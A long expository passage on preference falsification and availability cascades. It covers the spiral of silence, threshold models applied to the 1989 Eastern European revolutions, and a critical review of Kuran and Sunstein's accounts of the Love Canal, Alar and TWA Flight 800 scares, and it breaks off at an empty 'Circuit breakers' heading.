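The thresholds described so far depend on how many people are speaking now. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people also respond to which side seems to be gaining. In her account, people fear isolation and constantly watch the climate of opinion. Those who think their side is winning talk freely, and those who think it is losing say less. The side that talks then sounds larger than it is, which discourages the other side further, until people hear almost only one view in public.

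Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's main example of a spiral of silence was the West German election of 1965. For months her polls showed the two big parties close in voting intentions, while a growing number of voters expected the Christian Democrats to win. Near the end, intentions swung toward the Christian Democrats, and they won. The swing is consistent with a spiral of silence, but some voters may have just wanted to back the winner. Later surveys have generally found that people hold back when they feel outnumbered, but less than her theory suggests.

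People can stay silent even when no side is gaining support, if they misread one another. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton University students for *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). On the whole, students said they were less comfortable with the campus's drinking habits than the average student was, which cannot be true of students in general. The likely explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people at a party hide their own unease but assume the others' cheerfulness is sincere.

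Granovetter noticed that such ignorance can keep people from acting even when their thresholds have already been met. He was thinking of villages in which women adopt birth control only once enough of their neighbors have. If the women who use it keep this secret, others who would gladly follow never learn that enough of their neighbors already use it. An outsider would conclude that the village opposes birth control.

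People can also punish dissent from an opinion they do not hold themselves. Kuran and Sunstein treat this as an ordinary form of preference falsification, because punishing a group's enemies is a good way to win its affection. They imagine a New Yorker who knows that the evidence of danger from a waste dump is thin but still hints that an official who urges calm should lose his job for being weak on the environment. Her remark does more than silence would to discourage other doubters from speaking.

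In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy used a computer simulation to study how people come to enforce a norm they privately oppose. A few simulated people truly believed in the norm, and the great majority privately opposed it. Each person decided whether to comply and whether to press others to comply. When everyone could see the whole population, the few believers could not spread the norm. When people could see only their immediate neighbors, a handful of believers could dominate one small area. The disbelievers there complied, then began to enforce the norm on others, and it spread from neighborhood to neighborhood. Adding a few links between distant people stopped this, because someone with friends elsewhere could see that most people were not complying.

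A simulation shows only that its assumptions are enough to produce the result. Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy then looked for the behavior in real people, in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). Volunteers tasted wine in one experiment and judged an academic text in another. They learned that everyone else in their group except one dissenter had agreed on a dubious verdict. Many went along with the group, and those who did then publicly criticized the dissenter, even though they had been inclined to share the dissenter's view. In a third experiment, observers took people who enforced a norm to be sincere believers in it, so enforcement might help people who conform under pressure appear sincere.

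The person who attacks a doubter most sharply may be hiding a doubt. The experiments lasted minutes and involved strangers with little at stake, so they do not show how common such behavior is where jobs or friendships depend on it. The Czech playwright Václav Havel thought it close to universal under communism. In his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, a greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, and his customers hardly read it. But when every other shop has a sign, a shop without one stands out, and each greengrocer who displays the sign makes refusing harder for the others.

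### Eastern Europe in 1989

Several communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989. ZNetwork's *From the Berlin Wall to Today* gives the order of events. Marches in Hungary that spring pushed a reform-minded government toward negotiation, and in the summer the trade union party Solidarity won Poland's newly liberalized elections. In Leipzig, East Germany, the Monday marches grew from several thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on October 9, when the police did not shoot, and far more in the following weeks. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9. Students in Prague began demonstrating little more than a week later, and by the end of the month a general strike had helped to end one-party rule in Czechoslovakia.

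Well-placed observers did not foresee the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. The New York Review of Books notes that the Soviet Politburo did not even discuss Germany on the day the Berlin Wall came down. Baker, in *The year that changed everything*, recalls working for a firm that forecast events in the region and being unable to say from day to day what would happen next. A journalist writing for openDemocracy had expected Poland and Hungary to become nearly free that year, but thought East Germany would hold out and Moscow would never give it up. Some people did anticipate the change. Mueller, in *The Revolutions of 1989*, quotes an anonymous writer in a Polish underground paper who guessed in May 1988 that the era was close to its end.

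The people who marched were just as unprepared. *Now out of Never* reports a survey, taken a few months after the Wall opened, that asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% had expected it but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

This is partly because people do not know one another's private opinions. An East German knew her own opinion and those of a few friends, who probably resembled her. But even if she had known that most citizens hated the government, she could not have predicted the turn, because it depends on how many companions each person needs before joining in and whether there is a gap in the sequence of those thresholds. In the ten-person example, one woman's temper determined whether one person spoke out or nine did. Most people do not know their own threshold until they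 have to decide whether to join in.

Baker also remarks that it now seems obvious the Eastern bloc had to collapse under its own weight. Kuran gives several reasons why the collapse came to look inevitable. A successful revolution makes it safe to reveal old grievances, so evidence of discontent becomes plentiful where there had been very little. It also makes it prudent to exaggerate those grievances, and people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. Some would do so even without fear of the new government, just as more people claim to have voted for the winner of an ordinary election than really did.

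Historians then rely on the availability heuristic when they sort through this evidence. They recall signs that pointed toward revolution more easily than signs that pointed against it, because a revolution followed. Kuran notes that Marxist accounts of Russia in 1917 emphasize the strikes of the preceding decade but overlook that strikes had been far more frequent in the decade before that. He cites experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated what they and others could have foreseen. Training reduced this error but did not eliminate it. People also expect great events to have great causes, so a historian will look for a failing economic system before considering a minor cause, such as a rude clerk.

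Anyone who writes about a scare can be misled in the same way. After the meeting in the town where people had kept quiet about the dam, residents will remember years of unease, and some will remember more than they felt.

### Why a public signal works where grumbling does not

East Europeans grumbled constantly to people they trusted, telling jokes about their leaders and complaining in their kitchens. This carried little risk because it stayed private, but for the same reason it did little to bring anyone closer to protesting openly. A man who heard his cousin complain learned what his cousin thought, but not whether the strangers he would need beside him in the street agreed or had heard similar complaints.

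In a 1999 paper, described in University of Illinois lecture notes, the economist Michael Chwe studied how much people need to know about each other before they can act together. In his model, each person will revolt only if the total number of people revolting, including him, reaches his threshold. Each person knows the thresholds only of those who have talked to him. A similar puzzle shows why this matters. Ann, Ben, Cora and Dan live in four houses around a square, and each will sign a letter about the dam only if at least three people sign. Each has told the two next-door neighbors this, but not the person opposite.

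Ann knows that she, Ben and Dan are all willing, which makes three, and three is enough. But she doesn't know what Cora has told Ben. If Cora is unwilling, Ben knows of only two willing people, himself and Ann, and he won't sign. Ann can't count on Dan for the same reason. All four reason this way, so nobody signs, although all are willing and each knows of enough willing people. Their four private conversations could not give them the common knowledge they needed, but if Ann, Ben and Dan had all talked together, all three would have signed.

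A public act can create common knowledge immediately. By December 1989, Romanians had loathed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu for years, and protesters had been dying in the city of Timișoara for several days, but most of the country knew of this only from rumor and foreign radio. On December 21, Ceaușescu addressed a huge crowd in Bucharest on live television, in a rally meant to show his strength. Some people began to boo, and he faltered. Viewers across the country saw this and knew that everyone else watching had seen it too. He fled the capital the next day.

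Foreign broadcasts also showed people how widespread dissent was. RFE/RL's *It is enough that I speak* credits a reporter at the American-funded station with showing a nation the scope of its own movement, which might otherwise have lost momentum. RFE/RL quotes a Romanian listener who said of 1989, "We all knew because of the radio." RFE/RL has an interest in claiming this influence, but the Czechoslovak government also took the broadcasts seriously. In a report published by the Wilson Center, it expressed concern about anonymous anti-communist letters sent from Prague to high schools. It expected the letters to spread across the country and to be broadcast by Radio Free Europe and Voice of America. If a station that half the country listened to read such a letter aloud, each listener could infer that many others had heard it too.

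Some groups deliberately signal that opposition is widespread. Bueno de Mesquita's *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (2010) models a small vanguard that uses violence to change public beliefs about how widespread hostility to the government is. The model has two possible outcomes, one in which a revolution may occur and one in which it certainly will not. Kuran describes Khomeini using strikes and demonstrations in a similar way, and telling his followers not to shoot at the Shah's soldiers, who he said were their brothers and privately on their side. Such signals may exaggerate the size of the opposition, but if enough people believe them and act, the opposition becomes large.

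The engineer at the town meeting was sincere, but her speech would have affected her neighbors' thresholds in the same way even if she had been completely wrong about the seepage.

### When silence changes what people think

The ten people in Kuran's example keep their private views whatever they say, but real people's private views may change over decades. Someone who cannot test a dam or compare two economic systems relies partly on arguments heard from others. If the people who know the objections to the public view stay silent for long enough, their children and new colleagues never hear those objections and come to hold the public view sincerely. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's book, gives the extreme case of a person who has never heard that women should be as well educated as men, and so may not think of the idea. The book describes this as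 a passage from the unthinkable to the unthought.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults in the alarmed town privately doubt that the dam is failing, but none of them says so. Every ten years a quarter of the adults leave or die, and younger people who have heard only that the dam is failing take their place. If 20 in 100 of these newcomers doubt it anyway, the doubters fall to 50 in 100 adults after ten years, 43 after twenty and 37 after thirty. By then most adults believe the dam is failing, although nobody has changed their mind or inspected it.

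People's private opinions do sometimes shift toward what they wrongly believe others think. Prentice and Miller questioned Princeton students twice in one semester. The men's private comfort with drinking moved toward the level they mistakenly attributed to their fellow students, while the women's did not move. One semester at one university is thin evidence about the effects of decades of silence, but it shows people adopting a norm that existed mainly in their impressions of each other.

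In Eastern Europe, by contrast, many people turned out to have kept their doubts about socialism through four decades of official praise. Foreign radio, their families and their own experience of empty shops kept them aware of the counter-arguments. Silence probably erodes private doubt more thoroughly where people have no such experience of their own, as with a chemical that acts over thirty years.

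This limits what a signal can reveal. After three years of silence, many people in a town may still be privately worried, but after fifty years few may be. Their agreement may by then be sincere, but it is based on no more testing of the danger than the earlier pretense was.

### Can anyone test a threshold?

A theorist who picks the thresholds after the event can explain any outcome, attributing a revolt to a fall in someone's threshold and the lack of one to a gap in the sequence. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argued that accounts of the Arab uprisings assumed the cascade model rather than showing that it was correct. Kuran has used this kind of explanation for revolutions in France, Russia, Iran and Eastern Europe, and for the Arab uprisings in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, each time after the upheaval had begun. Granovetter had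 recognized the problem at the start, calling it "tautological" to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they acted.

Granovetter replied that economists face a similar problem. Nobody observes how much bread a household would buy at every possible price, yet demand curves are useful because economists can infer enough about them from other evidence. Kuran (1995) replied more boldly in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, predicting that revolutions will keep surprising everyone as long as people hide what they want. He is probably right, but his forecast does little to support his theory in particular, since revolutions would also surprise people if they resulted from many accidents.

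A more serious rival explanation is that people may all be reacting to the same thing and not to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which everyone on a street puts up an umbrella when a shower starts, without following anyone else. In 1989, Eastern Europeans had several shared signals to react to. The Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises* reported that December that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it possible to say aloud what everyone had known for years about the economy. His spokesmen joked about a "Sinatra doctrine", under which each country could do things its own way. If East Germans and Czechs all concluded that the tanks would stay in their barracks, they would have taken to the streets at roughly the same time even without a bandwagon effect.

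Kuran's model can also explain protests that grew because the government stopped punishing people, since that lowers everybody's threshold for joining. The model therefore cannot show whether people joined because the punishment stopped or because they saw others joining. The growth of the Leipzig marches from one Monday to the next looks more like people responding to each other, though each peaceful march was also evidence that the police would not shoot.

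To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict what happens in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds related to their circumstances, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the women's circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did much better than ordinary statistical methods, and many predictions were almost exact. When they explained less than half, it did worse. Even the good results are suspect, because some of the circumstances may have been consequences of adopting family planning.

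Another test is the order in which people join protests. In Kuran's 1989 version, everyone faces the same rewards and punishments, so those who dislike the government most should move first. In Egypt in 2011, moderate liberals and moderate conservatives started the protests, and the Muslim Brotherhood, a much harsher critic of President Hosni Mubarak, was among the last to join. The Brotherhood may well have had a higher threshold because it expected worse reprisals, but unless someone had measured the expected reprisals beforehand, this again means assigning the threshold after the event.

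The most direct test of a threshold model is to change what people believe about others and see whether they act differently. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang did this in Hong Kong for *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). They asked more than a thousand students whether they planned to join an annual pro-democracy march and how many fellow students they thought would go, then told some of them how many actually planned to go. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had guessed became less likely to go themselves, the opposite of what a threshold model predicts.

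The result fits Kuran's model poorly, and the payoff he dropped may explain why. The march was a legal, yearly event with little immediate danger, and students who cared about its success may have felt less needed once they knew it would be well attended. If so, thresholds govern behavior when fear keeps people at home, with each person joining once enough others do. Without that fear, expecting a larger crowd tends to make people less likely to join. Researchers could not safely run the same experiment in a police state to test the role of fear.

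In his review of Kuran's book, Rasmusen (1998) suggested that political scientists could estimate public and private opinion separately during the crucial weeks of a revolution. Kuran had hoped for similar research, and pointed to work on detecting changes in private opinion at the Allensbach Institute, Noelle-Neumann's polling organization. He also recognized that even with better polling, publishing a finding that a country was ready to revolt might start the revolution or prompt the government to crush it first.

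## Three American risk scares: Love Canal, Alar and TWA Flight 800

In the revolutions Kuran studied, people hid their anger and then showed it all at once. In the three American scares he studied with Sunstein, alarmed people spoke up while doubters kept quiet. Kuran and Sunstein judged the danger small in each case. They argue that neither memory nor social pressure alone is enough to explain such a scare. Frightened talk persuades some people, fear of blame silences others, and the silence makes the talk more persuasive.

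### How alarm and silence work together

Kuran and Sunstein use "cascade" only for cases in which some people's alarm frightens others, whose alarm frightens still more. Many people can become afraid at once without a cascade. When millions see the wreckage of a plane on television and each decides alone that flying is dangerous, they are all using the availability heuristic, but they have not influenced one another. A cascade requires that most people lack reliable information of their own and that people differ in how easily they are frightened. If they were all alike, they would all react at the same time.

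Availability entrepreneurs usually need help, and their campaigns can lead to new laws without anyone involved having examined the danger. In one common pattern, a campaign group gives selected information to members of Congress, who hold a hearing at which the group testifies. Reporters cover the hearing, sometimes using the group's own press releases or videotapes, and viewers assume they are seeing the results of an independent investigation. Viewers then write to Congress, legislators conclude that the public is worried, and they pass a law that gives the group more occasions for publicity.

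The campaigners may mean well. Every December, American newspapers run stories about lonely people killing themselves over the holidays, although the suicide rate is not unusually high then. Kuran and Sunstein trace the stories to suicide hotlines, which raise money most easily at the end of the tax year, and to reporters who don't check the claim. Such stories can prompt further suicides, but Kuran and Sunstein think the donations may prevent more deaths than the publicity causes. They also suspect that most campaigners believe their own warnings, because campaigners too hear mainly from people who agree with them.

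Doubters may not know why they stop objecting. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a woman living near a waste dump who thinks the newspapers are exaggerating. In the first weeks she finds neighbors who agree with her and a few skeptical editorials, but later she finds hardly any. When she finally joins in, she may not know whether the others have persuaded her or worn her down.

An official who orders precautions only to protect himself from blame can cause real fear. Residents see the order but not his reasons. They sensibly conclude that he has seen alarming data, so he then has more frightened residents to answer to.

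Only some dangers can easily set off such scares. People tolerate a risk less if someone else imposed it on them, if it threatens children, or if it comes from industry and not from nature. In the mid-1990s deer were causing about 500,000 road collisions a year in the United States, and about 100 people died in them in 1996, but waste dumps got far more coverage. Campaigners have to pick a danger that people are ready to fear, and people fear chemicals under a school much more readily than deer.

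### Love Canal, 1976 to 1980

In 1894 a developer named William T. Love began digging a canal at Niagara Falls, New York, to generate electricity, but he never finished it. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled the trench with about 21,800 tons of at least 200 chemicals, according to *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009). Hooker covered the waste with soil and sold the land for one dollar to the local school board, which opened an elementary school at its edge, and houses followed. Residents complained of chemical smells from the late 1950s onward, and after heavy rain and snow in 1976 and 1977 some of the waste came to the surface.

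Local newspapers began to report on burnt children and black sludge. Government tests found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in basements near the dump, and early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this but said the levels were not threatening. Kuran and Sunstein think officials made little effort to reassure people because they expected the anxiety to pass. But the *Love Canal Factpack* from CHEJ, the organization of the residents' leader, Lois Gibbs, says that a consulting firm had advised the city to cap the canal with clay and drain it, and that the city merely put window fans in a few contaminated houses.

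Gibbs, a housewife with two sick children, read the newspaper stories in June 1978 and started going door to door with a petition. The early steps in the cascade were mostly informational. Neighbors who had been feuding over their children's fights now compared air readings, though nobody could tell them what the readings meant. The health department cited studies showing no sign of leukemia but handed out figures without explaining them, and a mother of three sick children burst into tears because she took the numbers as proof that the dump had made them ill.

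On August 2, 1978, the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency. He advised residents to stay out of their basements and not to eat from their gardens, and he urged pregnant women and children under two to leave. He was singling out those most at risk, but the other residents took the order as evidence that they were in danger too. Gibbs told him that if the dump could hurt a pregnant woman, it could hurt the rest of them, and that leaving them there would be murder. Five days later President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency, the first for a man-made disaster, and the authorities paid to move the 239 families living closest to the canal. The Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022) reports that several hundred families joined Gibbs's homeowners' association within 48 hours of its founding, and that it eventually represented more than 90% of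 residents. People who join that quickly have probably already made up their minds, so the association may have brought worried residents together more than it made residents worry.

The reputational pressure is easiest to see among politicians. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election when residents screamed at him that he was killing their children. Within days of Carter's declaration, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say that the danger was overblown, and Carey and others toned down their statements, but the fear did not subside. According to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who now questioned the residents' interpretation risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Gibbs told residents to report every ailment to their doctors, even a couple of extra pimples. To stay in the news, she carried a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol. ABC broadcast a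 program called *The Killing Ground*.

In 1980 the Justice Department commissioned tests on 36 residents, and the scientist who ran them reported chromosome abnormalities in 11. Somebody leaked the result before other scientists had reviewed it, and in May the *New York Times* put it on the front page. In response, residents held two EPA officials hostage in the association's office. Within two days, on May 21, Carter declared a second emergency covering about 700 more families. Gensburg and colleagues criticize the study for testing a small group of volunteers, having no comparison group, and not hiding from the laboratory whose samples it was examining. A better-designed study later found no excess of abnormalities.

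In a statement that EPA (1980) issued the same day, Barbara Blum, the agency's deputy head, justified the move by citing "cumulative evidence of exposure." Kuran and Sunstein stress politics instead. Carter needed Carey's support against Senator Edward Kennedy for the Democratic nomination, and Carey soon got $15 million in federal help toward buying the families' houses. Both accounts may be partly true. In *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area*, a provisional draft that the state health department produced that April, Vianna, Polan and colleagues (1980) proposed that miscarriages and low birth weight might be early signs of poisoning at such sites, so at least some of the concern inside government was probably sincere.

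Congress passed the Superfund law before the end of the year, setting aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity began, but Love Canal got it passed. In polls, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on such dumps. An EPA study in 1987 found that Americans ranked waste sites above every other environmental problem. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund.

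### What the health studies found

Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that nobody had proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They relied partly on a 1982 EPA survey of 6,000 samples, which they quote as finding "no evidence of environmental contamination" at Love Canal. That cannot be right for the whole site, because EPA's *Five-Year Review Report* (2024) describes significant chemical contamination around the houses nearest the canal, and dioxin, a highly toxic compound, that had reached the sewers and creeks beyond. Conditions were better farther out. In 1988 the state divided the evacuated area into seven districts and judged four of them fit to live in. It ruled out housing in the other three unless they were cleaned up. A public agency eventually repaired and sold more than 260 of the abandoned houses.

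It is harder to establish whether the chemicals harmed anyone. New York State's health department interviewed 6,181 former residents between 1978 and 1982 and followed them through 1996. Gensburg and colleagues compared their cancer rates with those in the rest of the state outside New York City. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues did the same for death rates in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008). In the table, a value of 1 means that residents fared the same as other New Yorkers. If the range includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

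| Outcome, 1979 to 1996 | Residents' rate relative to the state's | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91 to 2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76 to 2.58 |
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16 to 1.66 |
| Deaths from injury | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.81 |

Total cancers and deaths are close to normal. Bladder and kidney cancers look high, and other research has linked them to chemicals like those in the canal, but there are too few cases to be sure. The excess of heart attacks disappears in a comparison with Niagara County, which suggests that something about the region, not the dump, explains it. The excess of fatal injuries remains, and it was largest among women, who had about twice the expected number of deaths in road accidents. Gensburg and colleagues could not rule out chemical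 effects on the nervous system or psychological stress as the cause. If it was stress, some of these deaths may have resulted from the scare and the upheaval that followed.

The strongest evidence that the residents' fears had some basis comes from births. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, traced 1,799 live births to women from the neighborhood. While they lived by the canal, the women were significantly more likely to deliver early than others in the state, and children conceived there included fewer boys than usual. Birth defects were more common than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996, though this could be due to chance. People who had lived closest to the canal also had higher levels of two of the dumped chemicals in their stored blood samples, so some of the waste had reached them.

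*Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats the state's results as vindicating the skeptics. It emphasizes that residents' rates of cancer, early death and birth defects were not especially high compared with the whole state, although it concedes that birth defects were twice as common as in the surrounding county. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, thought it was too early to say whether the skeptics were right. Nobody had measured what people breathed before 1978, so the researchers had to estimate each person's exposure from where in the area they had lived and when. Errors in such estimates tend to hide a real effect. The residents were also fairly young when the follow-up stopped, and many cancers take decades to appear.

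The evidence supports a narrower verdict than the one Kuran and Sunstein reached in 1999. The first evacuation, of families whose basements held chemicals from the dump, is easy to defend on what was known then and what has been learned since. The second rested partly on a study that should not have been front-page news. Their paper also makes an argument about priorities that doesn't depend on the canal having been harmless. While the country was frightened of waste dumps, smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and governments spent very little on fighting it.

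### Alar, 1989

Apple growers used Alar to keep fruit on the tree longer and make it look better. Alar contains a little of the chemical UDMH, and more forms when manufacturers heat the fruit to make juice or sauce. The EPA proposed a ban in 1985, but its scientific advisers thought the evidence was too weak, and the agency asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new animal studies. In January 1989, halfway through a two-year study, rats and mice that had eaten moderate amounts of Alar showed no increase in tumors, but rodents given high doses of UDMH did.

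The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used such findings to estimate that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to the chemical would get cancer from it. Kuran and Sunstein describe these as cancers by age six, but the council meant cancers at any time of life caused by what children ate before that age. On February 26 the CBS program *60 Minutes* presented the estimate in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and called Alar the most potent cancer-causing chemical in the food supply. The actress Meryl Streep helped launch a parents' campaign. The availability entrepreneurs left the clearest evidence of their intentions in the Alar case. Their stated plan was to repeat the message through so many outlets in a short time that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it, and to let the story keep spreading on its own.

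During the Alar scare, parents had no means of testing apples themselves, so they telephoned doctors and poison-control centers. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Schools took apples off the lunch menu and shops cleared their shelves. A principal could do this without believing in the danger, to avoid having to explain to parents why the cafeteria was still serving apples. But to parents, the removal looked like confirmation that apples were dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein add that no politician wanted to tell mothers to wait for more research, and that the EPA responded by announcing that it would seek easier rules for banning suspected carcinogens.

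Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. The growers begged Uniroyal to take Alar off the market, and in June the company stopped selling it for use on food in the United States.

By then the EPA had put the risk at one in 111,000, and it later lowered this to one in 250,000. Among a million exposed children, the council's estimate implies about 238 cancers, and the EPA's two estimates imply about 9 and 4. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people at all. Kuran and Sunstein take most of their facts on Alar from a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a severe critic of the campaign. He blamed the council's high figure on extreme assumptions about how much fruit children eat.

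The EPA nevertheless classed UDMH as a probable human carcinogen, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classes it as a possible one. Both classifications rest on animal studies, and neither measures how large the risk is at the doses found on apples. American regulators have often accepted no more than one extra cancer per million people from a residue in food, and four per million exceeds that limit. In the *Washington Post* in 1998, the toxicologist David Rall and the pediatrician Philip Landrigan defended the science behind the episode as solid. The courts dismissed the growers' lawsuit against CBS because the growers could not prove the broadcast false, which does not establish that it was true.

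A cautious regulator could therefore have withdrawn Alar in 1989 without any panic, and the EPA had said on February 1, before the broadcast, that it meant to do so. The evidence never supported parents' fear of a single apple. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that the withdrawal may even have harmed children by making apples more expensive, so that families ate less fruit, but they give no figures for this.

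### TWA Flight 800, 1996

On July 17, 1996, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris exploded off Long Island minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. Many Americans suspected a bomb or a missile. President Bill Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore. Forty-five days later it proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism, and within a month Clinton had signed most of them into law. The safeguards included machines to detect explosives in luggage and a system for picking out passengers whose bags needed closer attention. Taxpayers' direct share of the cost was an estimated $400 million a year, and the full cost to airlines and travelers apparently exceeded $6 billion.

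Kuran and Sunstein describe an informational cascade after the crash of TWA Flight 800, in which rumors of terrorism spread as people took one another's suspicions for evidence. They place the reputational part of the cascade in government. They write that there are indications, which they do not specify, that the responsible officials did not believe terrorism caused the crash but pretended to take the idea seriously because denying it would have seemed callous.

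In August 2000, a year after the article appeared, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the plane was brought down by an explosion of fuel vapor in its center tank, not by a bomb or missile. The most likely cause of the explosion was a short circuit in wiring outside the tank. In 2008, regulators ordered airlines to make the vapor in such tanks less likely to ignite. Kuran and Sunstein were therefore right that the evidence did not point to terrorism and that the new security measures had nothing to do with the cause of the crash.

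Their account of what officials privately thought is much less well supported, because officials could have sincerely taken the possibility of a bomb seriously that summer. Terrorists had destroyed another American 747 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and a truck bomb had killed 19 American servicemen in Saudi Arabia three weeks before the crash. In August 1996, while the commission was at work, laboratory tests found traces of explosives on pieces of the wreckage, which investigators later attributed to innocent causes such as a training exercise for bomb-sniffing dogs. The FBI's criminal investigation lasted sixteen months.

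The case also fits the theory less well than the other two. Under Kuran and Sunstein's definition, millions of people who draw the same conclusion from the same pictures do not form a cascade, and much of the reaction to the crash may have happened that way. The reaction took weeks, compared with two years at Love Canal.

Kuran and Sunstein also warned that the security measures adopted after Flight 800 could lead to more deaths. Flying had become far safer than driving, with fatal accidents per million miles falling from 0.011 in 1960 to 0.0005 in 1995, and extra cost and delay at airports would lead some travelers to drive instead. This is plausible, but in 1999 it was a prediction with no count of deaths to support it. After hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, it became hard to defend the idea that the country had worried too much about terrorism in the air. The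 passenger screening system introduced after Flight 800 flagged several of the hijackers that morning, but the only result was extra care with their checked bags. People who believed in 1996 that terrorists threatened American aviation were right, but the crash was not evidence for that belief.

### What three chosen cases can establish

Kuran and Sunstein say in a footnote that they picked these cases because the data illustrate well regulation driven by cascades instead of sound evidence. They add that their argument does not depend on the choice, and that a reader who thinks one alarm was justified disagrees only with their reading of that example. This is a fair defense of the mechanism, because a few examples are enough to show that such a process can occur, and Love Canal and Alar have most of its elements.

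The three cases are weaker support for Kuran and Sunstein's larger concern, which is that cascades often lead to wasteful law and that the government needs protection from them. Campaigners might set off 20 cascades in a decade, 15 over serious dangers and 5 over trivial ones. An article describing three of the trivial ones would read the same if the proportions were reversed. The examples cannot show how often public alarm is mistaken, because Kuran and Sunstein looked for mistaken alarms.

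The article also doesn't examine campaigns that failed. Many groups issue frightening reports every year that are soon forgotten, and without comparing those with the NRDC's report, we can't tell what made it different. Alar's earlier history allows a partial comparison. In the mid-1980s the EPA had already proposed a ban, and some supermarket chains had said they would stop taking treated apples, yet no national panic followed. The animal evidence was weaker then, but the most obvious difference in 1989 was a planned campaign with a television audience of tens of millions. This comparison, which the article doesn't make, modestly supports the theory.

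The Love Canal account is weakest in its evidence that people hid their doubts. Kuran and Sunstein write that preference and knowledge falsification were plainly present there, but their examples of people doing either are mostly invented for illustration, like the New Yorker who attacks a cautious official. For the actual residents they draw heavily on Gibbs's memoir, which describes the pressure she put on officials but could hardly include what her neighbors were afraid to tell her. They cite no secret ballot or anonymous survey from the neighborhood. Carey's change of tone in 1978 is the nearest thing to an observed gap between private belief and public statement, but it could equally mean that he had heard new evidence.

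Other causes could have produced much of the same behavior. Families left behind in 1978 owned houses that hardly anyone would buy, so they had a financial reason to demand relocation whatever they believed about cancer. Frightened people may also ignore probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), which also uses Love Canal and Alar as examples, reports an experiment in which people would pay about the same to remove a cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk varied tenfold. In another, people demanded similar payment for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%. A parent who reacts this way might accept the EPA's lower figure for Alar and still throw out the apples, without being influenced or pressured by neighbors.

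The missing comparisons also include serious dangers that went for decades without a cascade, and asbestos is among the worst. In 1930 two British investigators, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that men who had worked for many years in one asbestos factory had about ten times the usual rate of lung cancer. American use of asbestos kept rising until 1973. Victims typically fell ill twenty years or more after breathing the dust, a few at a time and in different towns, so reporters had no dramatic event to cover. Manufacturers also tried to keep the subject quiet. In 1935 the president of one American firm wrote to an executive at another that the less said about asbestos, the better off they would be. Wide publicity came only after the physician Irving Selikoff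 documented deaths among insulation workers in the 1960s. By the 1980s the alarm had reached school buildings, where undisturbed asbestos gives off very little dust, and Kuran and Sunstein list asbestos in schools among their further examples of scares. If they are right about the schools, Americans worried too little about asbestos workers for forty years and then too much about schoolchildren.

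## Whether officials should resist public alarm

Officials who followed public concern would have neglected workers exposed to asbestos for decades and then spent heavily on asbestos in school ceilings. Kuran and Sunstein want a government that can resist a sudden scare and also act on a danger nobody is talking about. Their critics answer that much of what looks like panic is a disagreement about values, which experts have no special authority to settle.

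### Circuit breakers

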